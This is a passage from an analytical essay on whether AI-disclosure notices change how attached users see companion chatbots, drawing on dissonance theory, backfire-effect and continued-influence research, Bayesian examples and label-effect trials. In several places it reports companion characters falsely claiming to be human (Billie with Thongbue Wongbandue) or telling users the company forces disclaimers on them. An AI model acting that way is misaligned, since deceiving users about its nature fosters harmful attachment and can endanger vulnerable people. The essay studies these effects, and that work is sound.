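| Action that is hard to undo | Perhaps, but taken for the relationship | Sometimes holds |
| Belief that events can refute | No false belief to refute | Fails, since no agreed test for consciousness exists |
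| Undeniable evidence, recognised | The notice repeats what the user already accepts | Fails, since the notice is only the company's word |
| Support from other believers | May hold, but there is no disproved belief to defend | Often holds |

The theory predicts that the first user will not double down, because the reminder gives them nothing to explain away. Martin's followers had to explain why the world was still there on 21 December. If the reminder hurts this user, it does so for other reasons, such as the sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

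It isn't clear that an emotionally attached user would feel any dissonance. Loving something while knowing it isn't human is a contradiction only for people who think love requires another human, and people who love their dogs evidently don't think so. A reminder can cause dissonance in users who privately think they shouldn't love a chatbot, and they may be the most likely to cut back or feel ashamed.

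The second user is closer to Martin's followers and, judging by the survey of Replika users, may not be rare. Some such users will have acted on their belief in ways that are hard to reverse, such as leaving a partner or telling their family. But no notice can prove them wrong, because their belief, unlike Martin's prophecy, does not predict an event on a set date that anyone could check. The user will most likely read the notice and go on believing, with no need to become more fervent.

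Some claims about a companion are as easy to check as the group's prediction of a flood. If a companion promises its user that it will remember her after the next update and then doesn't, this comes much closer to meeting the third and fourth conditions than any notice that the companion is an AI. On the 1956 account, an isolated user would then be expected to give up the belief, while one with supportive friends might decide that the company is holding the real companion prisoner and start telling others. Users in the #keep4o campaign also recruited others after losing GPT-4o, but the loss didn't refute anything that most of them believed, and they were asking OpenAI to bring back a product.

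Companion users differ most from a lone believer in 1954 on the fifth condition, social support. Someone who thinks their chatbot is conscious can find others who agree at any hour, and a forum can protect the belief by discouraging arguments about it, as the moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI do. The chatbot may also supply some of the support. *When Prophecy Fails* describes support from a group of convinced people, which a chatbot is not. But if Kelly's reading of that night is right, Martin recovered because Riecken, whom she trusted, came back into the room and told her that his doubts were gone. A companion chatbot can offer similar reassurance after every reminder, for instance by telling the user that the company forces it to show the message. Whether users take reassurance from a chatbot as Martin took it from Riecken is an open question, and a more useful one for regulators than whether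 reminders create zealots.

A user who believes they are talking to a human meets the third condition, because evidence can show whether that belief is true. Thongbue Wongbandue also partly met the first two, since he acted on his belief despite his doubts. But nobody around him shared the belief, and the 1956 account predicts that an isolated person will give up a belief when the evidence against it is undeniable. The notice in his chat was far from undeniable, whereas Bobrow's explanation eventually convinced the vice president at the teletype.

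### What the theory predicts now

The claim that disproof makes believers more fervent has little support, even where all five conditions hold, because its best-known case has been discredited and most later cases contradict it. An AI disclosure rarely meets all five conditions. So *When Prophecy Fails* is no reason to fear that reminders will strengthen false beliefs. Whether ordinary corrections can strengthen them, an outcome psychologists call the backfire effect, is a separate question with much better evidence.

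The broader theory of dissonance survives in a weaker form. People do seem to feel conflicted when they act against their opinions, but it is unclear whether the conflict is what changes their minds. If a reminder troubles attached users, the theory suggests that they could spend less time with the companion, decide that it is more than software, or decide that the notice doesn't matter. The theory doesn't reliably predict which they will choose, so legislators can't use it to determine whether a reminder will weaken attachment.

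Dismissing the notice is probably the easiest way to relieve the dissonance, since it takes no effort and leaves the relationship as it was, while giving up the companion means losing someone to talk to every night. If people tend to change whatever is easiest to change, most troubled users will close the message and continue the conversation.

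## Fact-checks that correct beliefs but leave attitudes alone

Researchers have run far more experiments on political fact-checks than on chatbot notices. A fact-check is a correction, which is meant to replace a false belief after someone has encountered the false claim. For about a decade, the best-known finding about corrections was the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. If this happened often, an AI disclosure might make a user who thinks their companion has feelings more convinced of it.

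### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2005 in which 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story. The story quoted President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some copies added a correction explaining that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The students then rated how much they agreed with the claim that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

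Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who had read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. Among everyone else, agreement was 13 percent with the correction and 22 percent without it. The two groups included only 33 conservatives, so the doubling depends on the answers of a few people.

The next spring, Nyhan and Reifler got a similar result with 197 students and the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. But when they repeated the weapons experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons claim. They also corrected a false belief they expected liberals to hold, that Bush had banned stem cell research. The correction worked on conservatives and centrists but made no clear difference to liberals. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*,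 Nyhan (2021) counts a backfire in two of the five experiments and complains that journalists took the earlier paper to mean that corrections never work.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who read an unwelcome fact think up arguments against it, and may end up with more arguments for their old view than they started with. This plausible explanation led other researchers to look for the "backfire effect" elsewhere. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to find it among liberals and conservatives alike. They showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and found one backfire, again on Iraqi weapons, which disappeared when they asked the question more simply. By the final version of their paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016), they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people,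 and no correction backfired. People moved further towards the truth when a correction suited their politics, but those who disliked a correction generally moved towards the truth too.

The earlier backfires may have been mostly noise. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 920 people rated 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mainly made of meat. About half of the participants saw corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among people who had seen its correction than among people who hadn't. Apparent backfires were most common for claims that people rated inconsistently over time, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate. When ratings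 are inconsistent, some will rise by chance, whether or not people saw a correction. How important people found a claim and how strongly they had believed it did not predict backfires.

Reviewing more recent work in *Factual corrections*, Porter and Wood (2024) call backfires "exceedingly rare" and suggest that study design may have produced them. The pattern seems to hold even for claims that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that supporters of Donald Trump changed their views about election fraud when randomly shown fact-checks.

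These experiments corrected beliefs about politics and science, and participants weren't romantically attached to the subjects of the corrections. The Mind Hacks blog post *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) rightly notes that Wood and Porter's results don't rule out a backfire for other attitudes in other contexts. Still, the claim that disclosures strengthen false beliefs about companions now needs evidence specific to companions. Campos-Castillo's separate worry, that reminders might encourage users to confide, doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief.

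### Correcting Trump's supporters

Nyhan and Reifler then worked with the main critics of their backfire paper to test whether a correction changes how people feel about the person it corrects. The first of two experiments in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) involved about 4,200 people in two samples in September 2016, during the presidential campaign. Some read an article about birdwatching. Others read a news story about Trump's convention speech, in which he described a country with rising crime. For some readers, the story included a fact-check citing official statistics that the murder rate in 2015 was half that of 1991. Two other versions added a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the statistics. In one of these, he also said that the FBI, which produced them, couldn't be trusted.

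The researchers then asked how crime had changed, on a scale where 5 meant the largest increase. These are the average answers of Trump supporters in one of the two samples:

| What Trump supporters read | Belief that crime had risen (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Birdwatching article, or the speech without a fact-check | 4.17 |
| Speech with the fact-check | 3.31 |
| Speech, fact-check and Manafort's denial | 3.62 |
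| Speech, fact-check, denial and attack on the FBI | 3.65 |

The fact-check clearly changed what Trump supporters believed, but it made no detectable difference to how favourably they rated Trump in either sample.

In the second experiment, people recruited online watched the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton and took a survey right after it. Trump had described jobs pouring out of Michigan and Ohio. A random half read that unemployment had fallen in both states, which made the beliefs of Trump's supporters more accurate by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, supporters who had read the correction were somewhat less likely to say that Trump had won the debate. But they liked him as much as the supporters who hadn't read it, and were just as likely to vote for him.

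This is the closest parallel in the fact-checking research to an attached user reading an AI disclosure. The supporters accepted the fact but stayed attached, presumably because their attachment had never depended on the murder rate. Similarly, someone who values a companion for its patience, or for always being available at 3 a.m., can accept that it is software and still have all the same reasons for liking it.

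The parallel between Trump's supporters and attached users is imperfect. Trump's supporters learned something they hadn't known, whereas many attached users already accept what the notice states, so it has even less room to change their beliefs. On the other hand, a disclosure could matter more to attached users, because a companion's nature is central to the relationship, while the murder rate is a side issue for a Trump voter. News that a human partner had been lying about who they were would probably do more damage than a corrected statistic. The researchers also tested a single correction at the height of a campaign, when loyalties are strongest, and they suggest that a series of corrections might have affected people's opinion of Trump more.

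Manafort's denials are relevant to chatbot characters that claim to be real. They reduced the correction of Trump supporters' beliefs by about a third or more in both samples, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure that difference precisely. Manafort was a campaign official whom readers met in one paragraph, whereas Billie, who told Thongbue Wongbandue that she was real, was the character he wanted to visit.

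### From belief to behaviour

Changing behaviour is harder still. In *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, Lee and Albarracín (2025) report an average correlation of 0.17 between beliefs and behaviour across earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). At that correlation, people's beliefs account for roughly 3 percent of the differences in what they do (0.17 squared is about 0.03).

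Lee and Albarracín expect a belief to influence behaviour when the person is deciding what to do, when only a few steps of reasoning separate the belief from the action, and when the person still remembers the connection. Beliefs about consequences, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", have an average correlation of 0.30 with behaviour, compared with about 0.12 for beliefs about whether something exists or what it is like.

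The disclosure "This is an AI" describes the companion. To conclude from it that they should log off, users have to reason that an AI can't care about them, that a companion that can't care isn't worth so much time, and that the time would be better spent elsewhere. They may disagree with any of these steps. Telling users what heavy use does to people would require fewer steps, but the evidence on that is contested, so a regulator might struggle to write a warning that is both true and alarming. Users also have to remember this reasoning, and those who have talked to a companion every night for a year may keep doing so out of habit, whatever they now think about its nature.

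Fact-checks rarely reach the people who need them. Nyhan cites a study of the weeks before the 2016 election in which only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Mandatory disclosures have an advantage here because they appear on the same screen as the companion. The effect of a correction can also fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. This is a reason to repeat corrections, but only for people who hold a false belief.

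### The warehouse fire

People may accept a correction and still be influenced by the original claim. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. According to an early report, cans of paint and gas cylinders had been in the closet where the fire started. A later report corrected this and stated that the closet had been empty. Readers generally remembered the correction when asked, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when explaining features of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

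Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study of eye movements during reading, lists memory, reasoning and decisions among the things that retracted information still affects. A common explanation, which Lee and Albarracín describe, is that people build a mental model of what happened and prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. Without the paint, the readers could not explain the thick smoke. When Johnson and Seifert supplied another cause, evidence of arson, people relied on the paint and gas much less.

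Researchers disagree about how much corrections achieve overall. Chan and Albarracín pooled 245 results from 75 studies of scientific misinformation and estimated an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so the average could be zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reply that the null result came from wrongly pooling two kinds of effect. How much corrections help is not quite the same question as how much of a false claim's effect remains afterwards. On the second question, Nyhan concludes from an earlier meta-analysis that corrections usually undo only part of the damage, even when researchers measure beliefs immediately afterwards.

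A companion chatbot may remember that a user's mother was in hospital, ask how she is, and seem relieved when she comes home. The user can explain all of this by believing that the companion cares about them. From the notice "This is an AI", the user learns that the companion isn't a person but gets no other explanation for its kindness, so they may accept the notice and still reason as though the companion cared. A better correction would offer another explanation, for example that the app stores facts about the user and that the company trained the model to write what a caring friend would write. North Carolina's proposed text, which describes the companion as a statistical model built to mimic conversation, comes closer to this than New York's single sentence.

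But some people may hold on to their story even then, especially if they helped build it. Lee and Albarracín describe an experiment in which participants read case studies suggesting that people who like risk make better, or worse, firefighters. They kept believing in the link after learning that the cases were made up, particularly if the researchers had first asked them to explain it. Attached users have often spent months explaining their companion's behaviour to themselves. They also want the story to be true, while Johnson and Seifert's readers presumably didn't care about the paint.

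### Motivated reasoning or a different starting point

The standard account of motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence in favour of a welcome conclusion, is a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She distinguished between accuracy goals, which lead people to look for the right answer, and directional goals, which lead them to look for a way to reach a particular answer. She also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable to them. This limit is weak for companion chatbots, because nobody can prove that a chatbot has no feelings, so a user who wants to believe that it does can easily find a justification.

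Two people can respond differently to the same notice because they held different beliefs beforehand or trust the company to different degrees. So a user who reads a notice and doesn't change their mind is not necessarily engaging in motivated reasoning.

Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that their companion has feelings, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees a notice stating that it has none. The user thinks such a notice is three times as likely to appear if the companion has no feelings as if it does. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, they should divide their odds by three. The odds become 3 to 1, so the user is now 75 percent sure.

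Suppose the user thinks the law requires the company to show the notice whether or not it is true. The notice is then equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and the user stays at 90 percent. This is not irrational, and it doesn't require the user to want to believe that the companion has feelings. Another user might think that companies deny feelings mainly when they have something to hide. If that user thinks the notice is twice as likely when the companion does have feelings, their odds double. The table shows all three cases for users who start out with different beliefs. All the numbers are invented.

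| Sure at the start that it has feelings | Notice three times likelier if it has none | Notice equally likely either way | Notice twice as likely if it has feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% | 99.5% |

A user whose confidence drops from 99 to 97 percent looks stubborn next to one whose confidence drops from 90 to 75, but both have given the notice about the same weight. A researcher who looked only at the percentages could easily mistake a strong prior belief for motivated reasoning.

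The right-hand column shows a backfire without any motivated reasoning. This weakens Nyhan and Reifler's argument that conservatives who merely distrusted the media would have ignored the correction rather than moved the other way. Their argument is right if distrust means a ratio of 1. But someone who thinks a source tends to mislead on purpose can reasonably take its denial as a sign that the claim is true.

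The example applies only to a notice about feelings. New York's notice states that the user isn't communicating with a human, which is true whether or not the companion has feelings. For users who already know this, the ratio is 1 however much they trust the notice. Repetition doesn't help much either. Three independent notices, each with a ratio of three, would lower the user's odds from 9 to 1 to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. But the fourth reminder of the day comes from the same company, under the same law, with the same wording as the first, so it gives the user no new evidence. A defender of periodic reminders has to argue, as Bores does, that they bring back a belief the user already holds.

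The same difficulty affects the Trump experiments. Trump supporters who read the news story with the fact-check rated it less accurate and less fair than those who read it without. In one of the two samples, they also clearly trusted federal crime statistics less. This looks like motivated reasoning, which is how Nyhan and colleagues interpret it. But someone who is fairly sure that crime is rising and then reads that it has halved should probably become a bit less sure about crime and trust the source a bit less, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 30 degrees in a snowstorm.

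How to improve a notice that isn't working depends on why it fails. If a user doesn't trust the company, a more credible message might persuade them. If they want the companion to have feelings because they are lonely, better evidence will probably do little, and it would be more useful to help with their loneliness. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to change how much people want a conclusion while keeping their prior beliefs and trust the same, which is difficult to do with affection for a chatbot.

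### Wanting company and seeing a mind

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a trial by two Princeton psychologists, measured that kind of wanting but didn't change it. The trial randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, filled in four surveys along the way.

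Before learning which task they would do, participants rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to at that moment. In later surveys they rated how much their chatbot or game could feel things like pain and love, how conscious it was, and how human it seemed. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for seeing such qualities in something that isn't human. The survey questions referred to "the Replika chatbot", so everyone who rated its capacity for love had just read that it was a chatbot.

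Three weeks of using Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the word games. But within the Replika group, people who had wanted connection more at the start saw the chatbot as more human, with a correlation of 0.40. Loneliness didn't predict this (0.03). Those who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better.

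We would expect this if people see a mind in the chatbot because they want one there. But people who want company may also talk to Replika more openly and get warmer replies, which would give them more apparent evidence of a mind. In that case they would be basing their belief on what they saw, as in the invented example. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Guingrich and Graziano also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They proposed that wanting connection leads people to see the chatbot as human, which in turn makes it affect their social lives more. They estimated the strength of this path by multiplying the strengths of its two links, 0.54 and 0.30, to get 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33). That is more than half of the total association of 0.29, and the remaining 0.13 could be due to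 chance.

The researchers randomised only who got Replika and who got word games, not who wanted connection or who saw the chatbot as more human, so the randomisation doesn't show that this is cause and effect. Participants reported their anthropomorphism and the effect on their social lives in the same surveys, so the influence could run the other way, and people who felt that Replika was helping them may have come to see it as more human. Something else, such as enthusiasm for AI, could also have raised both ratings.

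The word-game results give a reason to suspect this. People who saw more humanity in the games also reported a greater effect on their social lives, and the link was as strong as with Replika (0.31 against 0.30). Seeing a mind in Wordle probably does little for friendships, so a likelier explanation is that some people give higher ratings to everything. On a separate, more detailed questionnaire about social health, people who saw more of a mind in Replika scored no differently from the rest.

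The link between wanting connection and seeing a mind in the chatbot is better supported. It was absent among the word-game players, and participants rated their desire for connection before they used Replika, so the chatbot couldn't have caused that desire. People who want company may still differ from others in many other ways. The link remained after Guingrich and Graziano accounted for 28 other traits and opinions, but 78 people are too few to separate that many influences with much confidence.

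Few participants seem to have become attached. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. The researchers paid the Replika users to chat for ten minutes a day, and people who choose to spend three hours a day with a companion may well be different.

If the proposed chain does apply to such users, a disclosure that made the companion seem less human might weaken its hold on them, but it might also take away something they find helpful, since the people who saw Replika as most human also reported the most benefit from it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how human a chatbot seems to different people, then measure what they do as well as what they report.

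## Experiments that label a conversation partner as AI

Researchers can show two groups of people the same messages and tell one group that a person wrote them and the other that an AI did. The difference between the groups' responses is the label effect. These experiments are the closest laboratory equivalent of an AI disclosure, because the groups differ only in who they believe wrote the messages.

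Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used this method to study how closeness begins. Students at German universities, aged 18 to 35, spent 15 minutes online with a stranger of their own gender, and the two took turns answering the same personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Psychologists have long used this exercise to make strangers feel close quickly.

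The researchers had actually collected the stranger's answers beforehand, some from six students in a laboratory and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google language model. In February 2024, the model had generated six student characters and answered as them. The website delayed many of the replies by a few seconds to make the exchange seem live.

Two overlapping studies had 492 participants in total. The study that tested the label had 334, of whom 164 believed their partner was human and 170 believed it was an AI. About half of each group read answers written by people, and the other half read answers written by the model. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

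| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness at the end (nine-step scale) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Rise in closeness during the personal questions | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Words written in reply | 198 | 182 |
| Share of words about oneself, emotions and other people | 34.1% | 34.1% |

The AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 steps, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. It accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation between people (partial eta squared 0.015, 95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.05), so the true share could be close to zero or about three times the estimate. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote about 8 percent less. Kleinert and colleagues interpret this as lower motivation, though people may also write less because they feel less close.

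Closeness still grew a good deal under the AI label. Participants first rated it after three warm-up questions, before the personal ones. Subtracting the rise from the final score shows that a gap of roughly 0.27 steps between the label groups already existed then. The gap widened by only about 0.18 steps during the personal questions, which could easily be chance. The label therefore seems to have worked mainly by lowering what people expected of their partner at the start. This modestly supports a notice before the first conversation but is less encouraging for a reminder, which arrives after the relationship has formed.

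In the warm-up, every partner gave a name, an age of 25, a home town and a subject of study, so students who had just learned that they would be talking to an AI then read that it was a 25-year-old student. Thongbue Wongbandue faced the same contradiction when Billie described her life beneath a label with the letters "AI". The students were healthy, and most of them presumably took the biography as fiction, but they still grew closer to the character.

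### Whether people confide more in a machine

Campos-Castillo's worry that reminders might deepen attachment depends on people confiding more in something they know isn't human. Kleinert and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of words about oneself, emotions and other people was nearly the same whether the partner was labeled human or AI. People who believed they were writing to an AI wrote less overall, so they probably revealed slightly less.

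However, counting words is a crude way to measure confiding. A student who writes "I love my family" scores higher than one who admits to shoplifting in plain language. The questions also asked for things people readily tell friends, such as a treasured memory, whereas the advantage of a listener who can't judge or gossip should be greatest for shameful secrets.

A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues supports Campos-Castillo better. An animated figure on a screen interviewed people about themselves. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of opening up, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. In a 2018 study, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner found that people benefited as much from talking about their feelings when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought it was a person.

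So it is plausible that people sometimes confide more in a machine, but probably not in every kind of conversation. Participants in all three experiments learned what their partner was before they started, so the results can't show what a reminder partway through would do.

### The same words under two labels

The label effect also appears when people receive sympathy or advice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak. Participants wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label separately, so some AI replies were labeled as human and some human replies as AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and more connected to the writer, but an AI label lowered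 the ratings.

A later study by Matan Rubin and colleagues, which Wenger and colleagues also describe, used only AI replies and still found that people rated them as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. People were also less impressed by a reply labeled as human if they suspected the author had used AI to edit it. But in another study, outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones regardless of the label. The label may matter more to people who want comfort than to people judging comfort offered to someone else.

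*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. Its 2,280 participants read four short exchanges, on subjects such as giving up smoking, in which a patient asked a question and received an answer. Everyone saw the same answers, but the stated author was a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. In the first of two studies, people found the answers attributed to an AI less empathetic and less reliable than those attributed to a doctor, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, but equally easy to understand. In the second study, the AI label also made people less willing to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

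At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought a doctor had written them, 19.3 percent saved it, compared with 18.5 percent of those who thought an AI had. The AI label lowered people's opinion of the advice but did not measurably reduce their interest in the source. Saving a link takes one click and may show only curiosity, but it was the only measure of behavior rather than opinion, and it resembles returning to an app more than a rating does.

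In Reis and colleagues' second study, 137 of the 1,367 people who finished gave the wrong answer when asked at the end who had written the advice, and the researchers excluded them. Some may have only confused the AI with the doctor working with an AI. But if a tenth of paid participants in a short study got the label wrong, a line of text above a chat is likely to inform users even less reliably.

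In all these experiments, the researchers decided which label participants saw, whereas users of companion chatbots choose to talk to an AI. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between a human and an AI. In their first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each, and later received replies to up to two of them.

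In the four studies, people chose the human over the AI 57 to 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard. The gap was over 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It was about 0.2 points when the human replies came from a selected set, some by trained crisis responders, and 0.26 when the replies addressed people's own situations. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort.

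Because people rated only the replies they had picked, the higher ratings may partly reflect who chose the AI and when. The preference for humans is clearer but fairly weak. If the label had made no difference, people would have chosen the human half the time, so it changed roughly one choice in ten. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of the participants mostly chose the AI. People who download a companion app are more like this quarter than like the average participant, and the AI label hasn't put them off.

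### What the other group believed

The label effects in these studies are fairly consistent, at roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. But each study compares people who believe they are dealing with an AI to people who believe they are dealing with a human, and few companion users believe the latter. A better study of these users would compare people who know that the chatbot is an AI to people who know it and have just been reminded.

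Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users, of whom 50 think that a person is typing. A notice corrects all 50 and lowers their closeness by 0.45 steps on the nine-step scale, as in the German experiment. If the notice doesn't affect the other 950, the average user feels about 0.02 steps less close. The notice may still matter a great deal to the 50, and it may save the life of one who is about to leave for the station to meet that person. But the experiments give no reason to expect a change in the other 950, because none of them tested telling people something they already knew.

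Alex Bores would reply that the 950 haven't really kept the information in mind, so a reminder could affect them as if they had just learned it. If so, the label effect is probably about the most a reminder could achieve, since it measures the full difference between believing a partner is human and believing it is an AI. The reminder would also have to work on an existing bond. Somebody who has talked to a companion for a year has much more evidence of what the conversations are like than the students, who had only a label and a few lines of biography when they first rated their partner.

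The students were also unlike the users lawmakers worry about. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems and anyone receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. Participants met their partner once, for 15 minutes, and the partner's replies were written in advance, so they never responded to what participants said. A label may have less effect when a companion remembers its user and responds to them, or when it runs on a newer model than PaLM 2, which was already out of date when the study appeared. These limits mostly suggest that the effect would be smaller for attached users, though the same label might hurt an isolated person more.

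### When everyone knows it is an AI

Other trials tell all participants that they are talking to an AI and vary how it behaves. The largest is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used an app designed for companionship.

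Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's manner with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activations while it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so that it joked, talked about its feelings, claimed experiences and expressed interest in the friendship. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Each participant kept one of five settings, from very cold to very warm, throughout the study. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations.

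Participants knew the model was an AI, because the weekly survey asked them to rate statements such as "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations". Its manner still affected how attached they became. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had a warm model felt 10.3 points more understood than those who had a cold one, and were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. On the scale between "tool" and "friend", they placed the AI 14.5 points closer to "friend", although on average people still leaned towards "tool". Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points higher.

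A warm manner also changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, those with a warm model rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious and having feelings, though most participants still thought that it wasn't conscious. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and a month later the change in whether they believed AI was actually conscious and had feelings was too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary friendly conversation over a few weeks seems to encourage the belief that a chatbot has feelings, which New York's notice doesn't address.

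Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth, and the typical 2025 model was a little cooler than the moderately warm one. People also tired of the warm models. They found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of each week increased, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the model.

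The researchers compare this to the way addicts can come to want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants and estimate that warmth caused one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate was one for every 11 when they compared people who discussed their emotions with a warm model to people who discussed politics with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word for these cases, since the researchers measured wanting with a single question about sadness and classified people by whether their ratings were rising or falling, however slightly.

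At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either finish immediately or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to their AI. 44 percent stayed. This is the trial's best measure of behaviour, and on average people were no more likely to stay with warm models than with cold ones, because goodbyes were common with both the coldest model and the moderately warm one. People may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. But the result suggests that warmth may affect what people report more than what they do.

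Four weeks of warm conversation neither improved nor harmed emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment among people who know it is an AI, but it does not show that this attachment hurt them.

An earlier four-week trial, which Kirk and colleagues cite, randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or open-ended. At first the voice versions seemed better than text at easing loneliness, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. In every version, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

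*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an article from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, describes a smaller trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The trial can't separate the effect of the label from that of the conversation, since a fellow student might also meet them in person. If the conversation made the difference, labelling the AI more clearly would help these students only if it led them to talk to someone else instead.

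### Label against behaviour

The German experiment measured the effects of the label and of the partner's words on the same people and the same scale, so the two can be compared. Among the 334 participants, the AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 steps, while AI-written answers raised it by 0.34 steps compared with human-written ones, though the second difference could be chance. Among those who believed their partner was human, AI-written answers raised closeness by 0.63 steps. The partner's words therefore seem to have mattered about as much as the label. The model's characters wrote more about themselves, their emotions and other people than the students in the laboratory did.

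The table puts these differences beside those from Kirk and colleagues' trial by converting each to points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What differed between the groups | Outcome | Difference (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner labelled AI instead of human (Kleinert and colleagues) | Closeness | −5.6 |
| Answers written by AI instead of people (Kleinert and colleagues) | Closeness | +4.3 (could be chance) |
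| Warm model instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Warm model instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | Seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |
| Warm model instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Warm model instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Emotional topics instead of politics (Kirk and colleagues) | Reliance on the AI | +8.6 |

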